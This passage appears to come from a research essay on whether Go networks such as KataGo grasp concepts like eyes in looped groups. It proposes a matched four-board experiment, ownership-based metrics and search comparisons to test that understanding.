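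The evidence does not fully support Lomasov and colleagues' conclusion that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. They fitted the classifiers to ordinary positions, so a drop in accuracy could mean that the classifiers transferred badly even though the network still represented the idea. The experiment also doesn't measure whether shuffling the starting positions made the network choose worse moves or give worse scores. The remaining accuracy suggests that at least some of what the classifiers detected carries over to shuffled starting positions.

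### A test with matched pairs

A better test would change the concept while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Wang and colleagues did part of this with looped groups in Go, opening or closing the loop without changing the group's fate. A fuller test would also change the group's fate but not the loop. As Wu argued, eyes suit such a test better than liberties.

In this diagram, X is black and O is white. The white stones outside belong to safe groups, and the white group inside has two eyes.

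```
15  O O O O O O O O O O O
14  O O O O X X O O O O O
13  O O O O X . X O O O O
12  O O X X X X X X X O O
11  O . X O O O O O X . O
10  O O X O . O . O X O O
 9  O . X O O O O O X . O
 8  O O X X X X X X X O O
 7  O O O O X . X O O O O
 6  O O O O X X O O O O O
 5  O O O O O O O O O O O
    C D E F G H J K L M N
```

Black's group has eyes at H13 and H7, so it is alive. A black stone on H7 would fill one eye and leave the group dead. Changing the stone on L12 from black to white would open the loop without disconnecting the rest of the group. Making neither change, either one, or both gives four boards.

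| Board | Change to the diagram | Correct result | Prediction if the network counts eyes twice in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eyes, closed loop | None | Alive | Alive |
| Two eyes, open loop | L12 becomes white | Alive | Alive |
| One eye, closed loop | Black stone on H7 | Dead | Alive |
| One eye, open loop | Both changes | Dead | Dead |

The last column follows from Wu's hypothesis that the network's count goes around the loop. If the network failed only because the position is strange, it should also make errors on the open boards, which look almost as strange. A network that classified every large group as alive would get both two-eyed boards right and both one-eyed boards wrong.

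KataGo's ownership predictions, averaged over the group's stones and scaled from 0 to 1, give an estimate *a* of how likely the group is to survive. The effect of the second eye is then

$$D_{\text{closed}}=a_{2,\text{closed}}-a_{1,\text{closed}},\qquad D_{\text{open}}=a_{2,\text{open}}-a_{1,\text{open}}$$

where the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the number of eyes. A network with a general rule should score close to 1 on both. If *D*<sub>open</sub> is close to 1 and *D*<sub>closed</sub> is close to 0, the network can use the second eye to judge the group, but not when the group forms a loop.

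To keep the comparison fair, every version of the group has at least five liberties, because KataGo's hand-written inputs mark groups with up to three. The network should receive the same recent moves for all four boards, because an odd move history caused some of the errors that Lan and colleagues found. The score on the rest of the board should be close enough that the group, whose life or death is worth about 60 points, decides the game. KataGo's training goal then rewards judging the group correctly.

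The testers would build the same four boards for loops of about 20 to 50 stones, varying the location, the outline and the positions of the eyes and the opening. They should choose all the shapes before running an engine on them, and have an exact solver or strong players confirm each result. With 400 independently chosen shapes of each size, not counting rotated copies, the measured error rate would have a margin of error of at most about five percentage points.

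The engine should score each board without search, then with, for example, 128 and 4,096 visits. In the one-eyed version above, White needs five moves to capture the group, so search has a fair chance of correcting the evaluator. If the errors disappear at 128 visits, the gap in the evaluator hardly affects how the engine judges a position already on the board. Club players should judge the same boards, mixed with ordinary positions and without any hint about loops.

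If *D*<sub>closed</sub> stays high for short loops and falls as they get longer, the network has a rule that works only over a limited range. The researchers could train a copy on loops of up to 30 stones and test it on longer ones to see whether training can extend that range. If the copy still fails, they could check whether its earlier layers evaluate the group correctly before later layers override them, as happened with the puzzle solutions Leela discarded.
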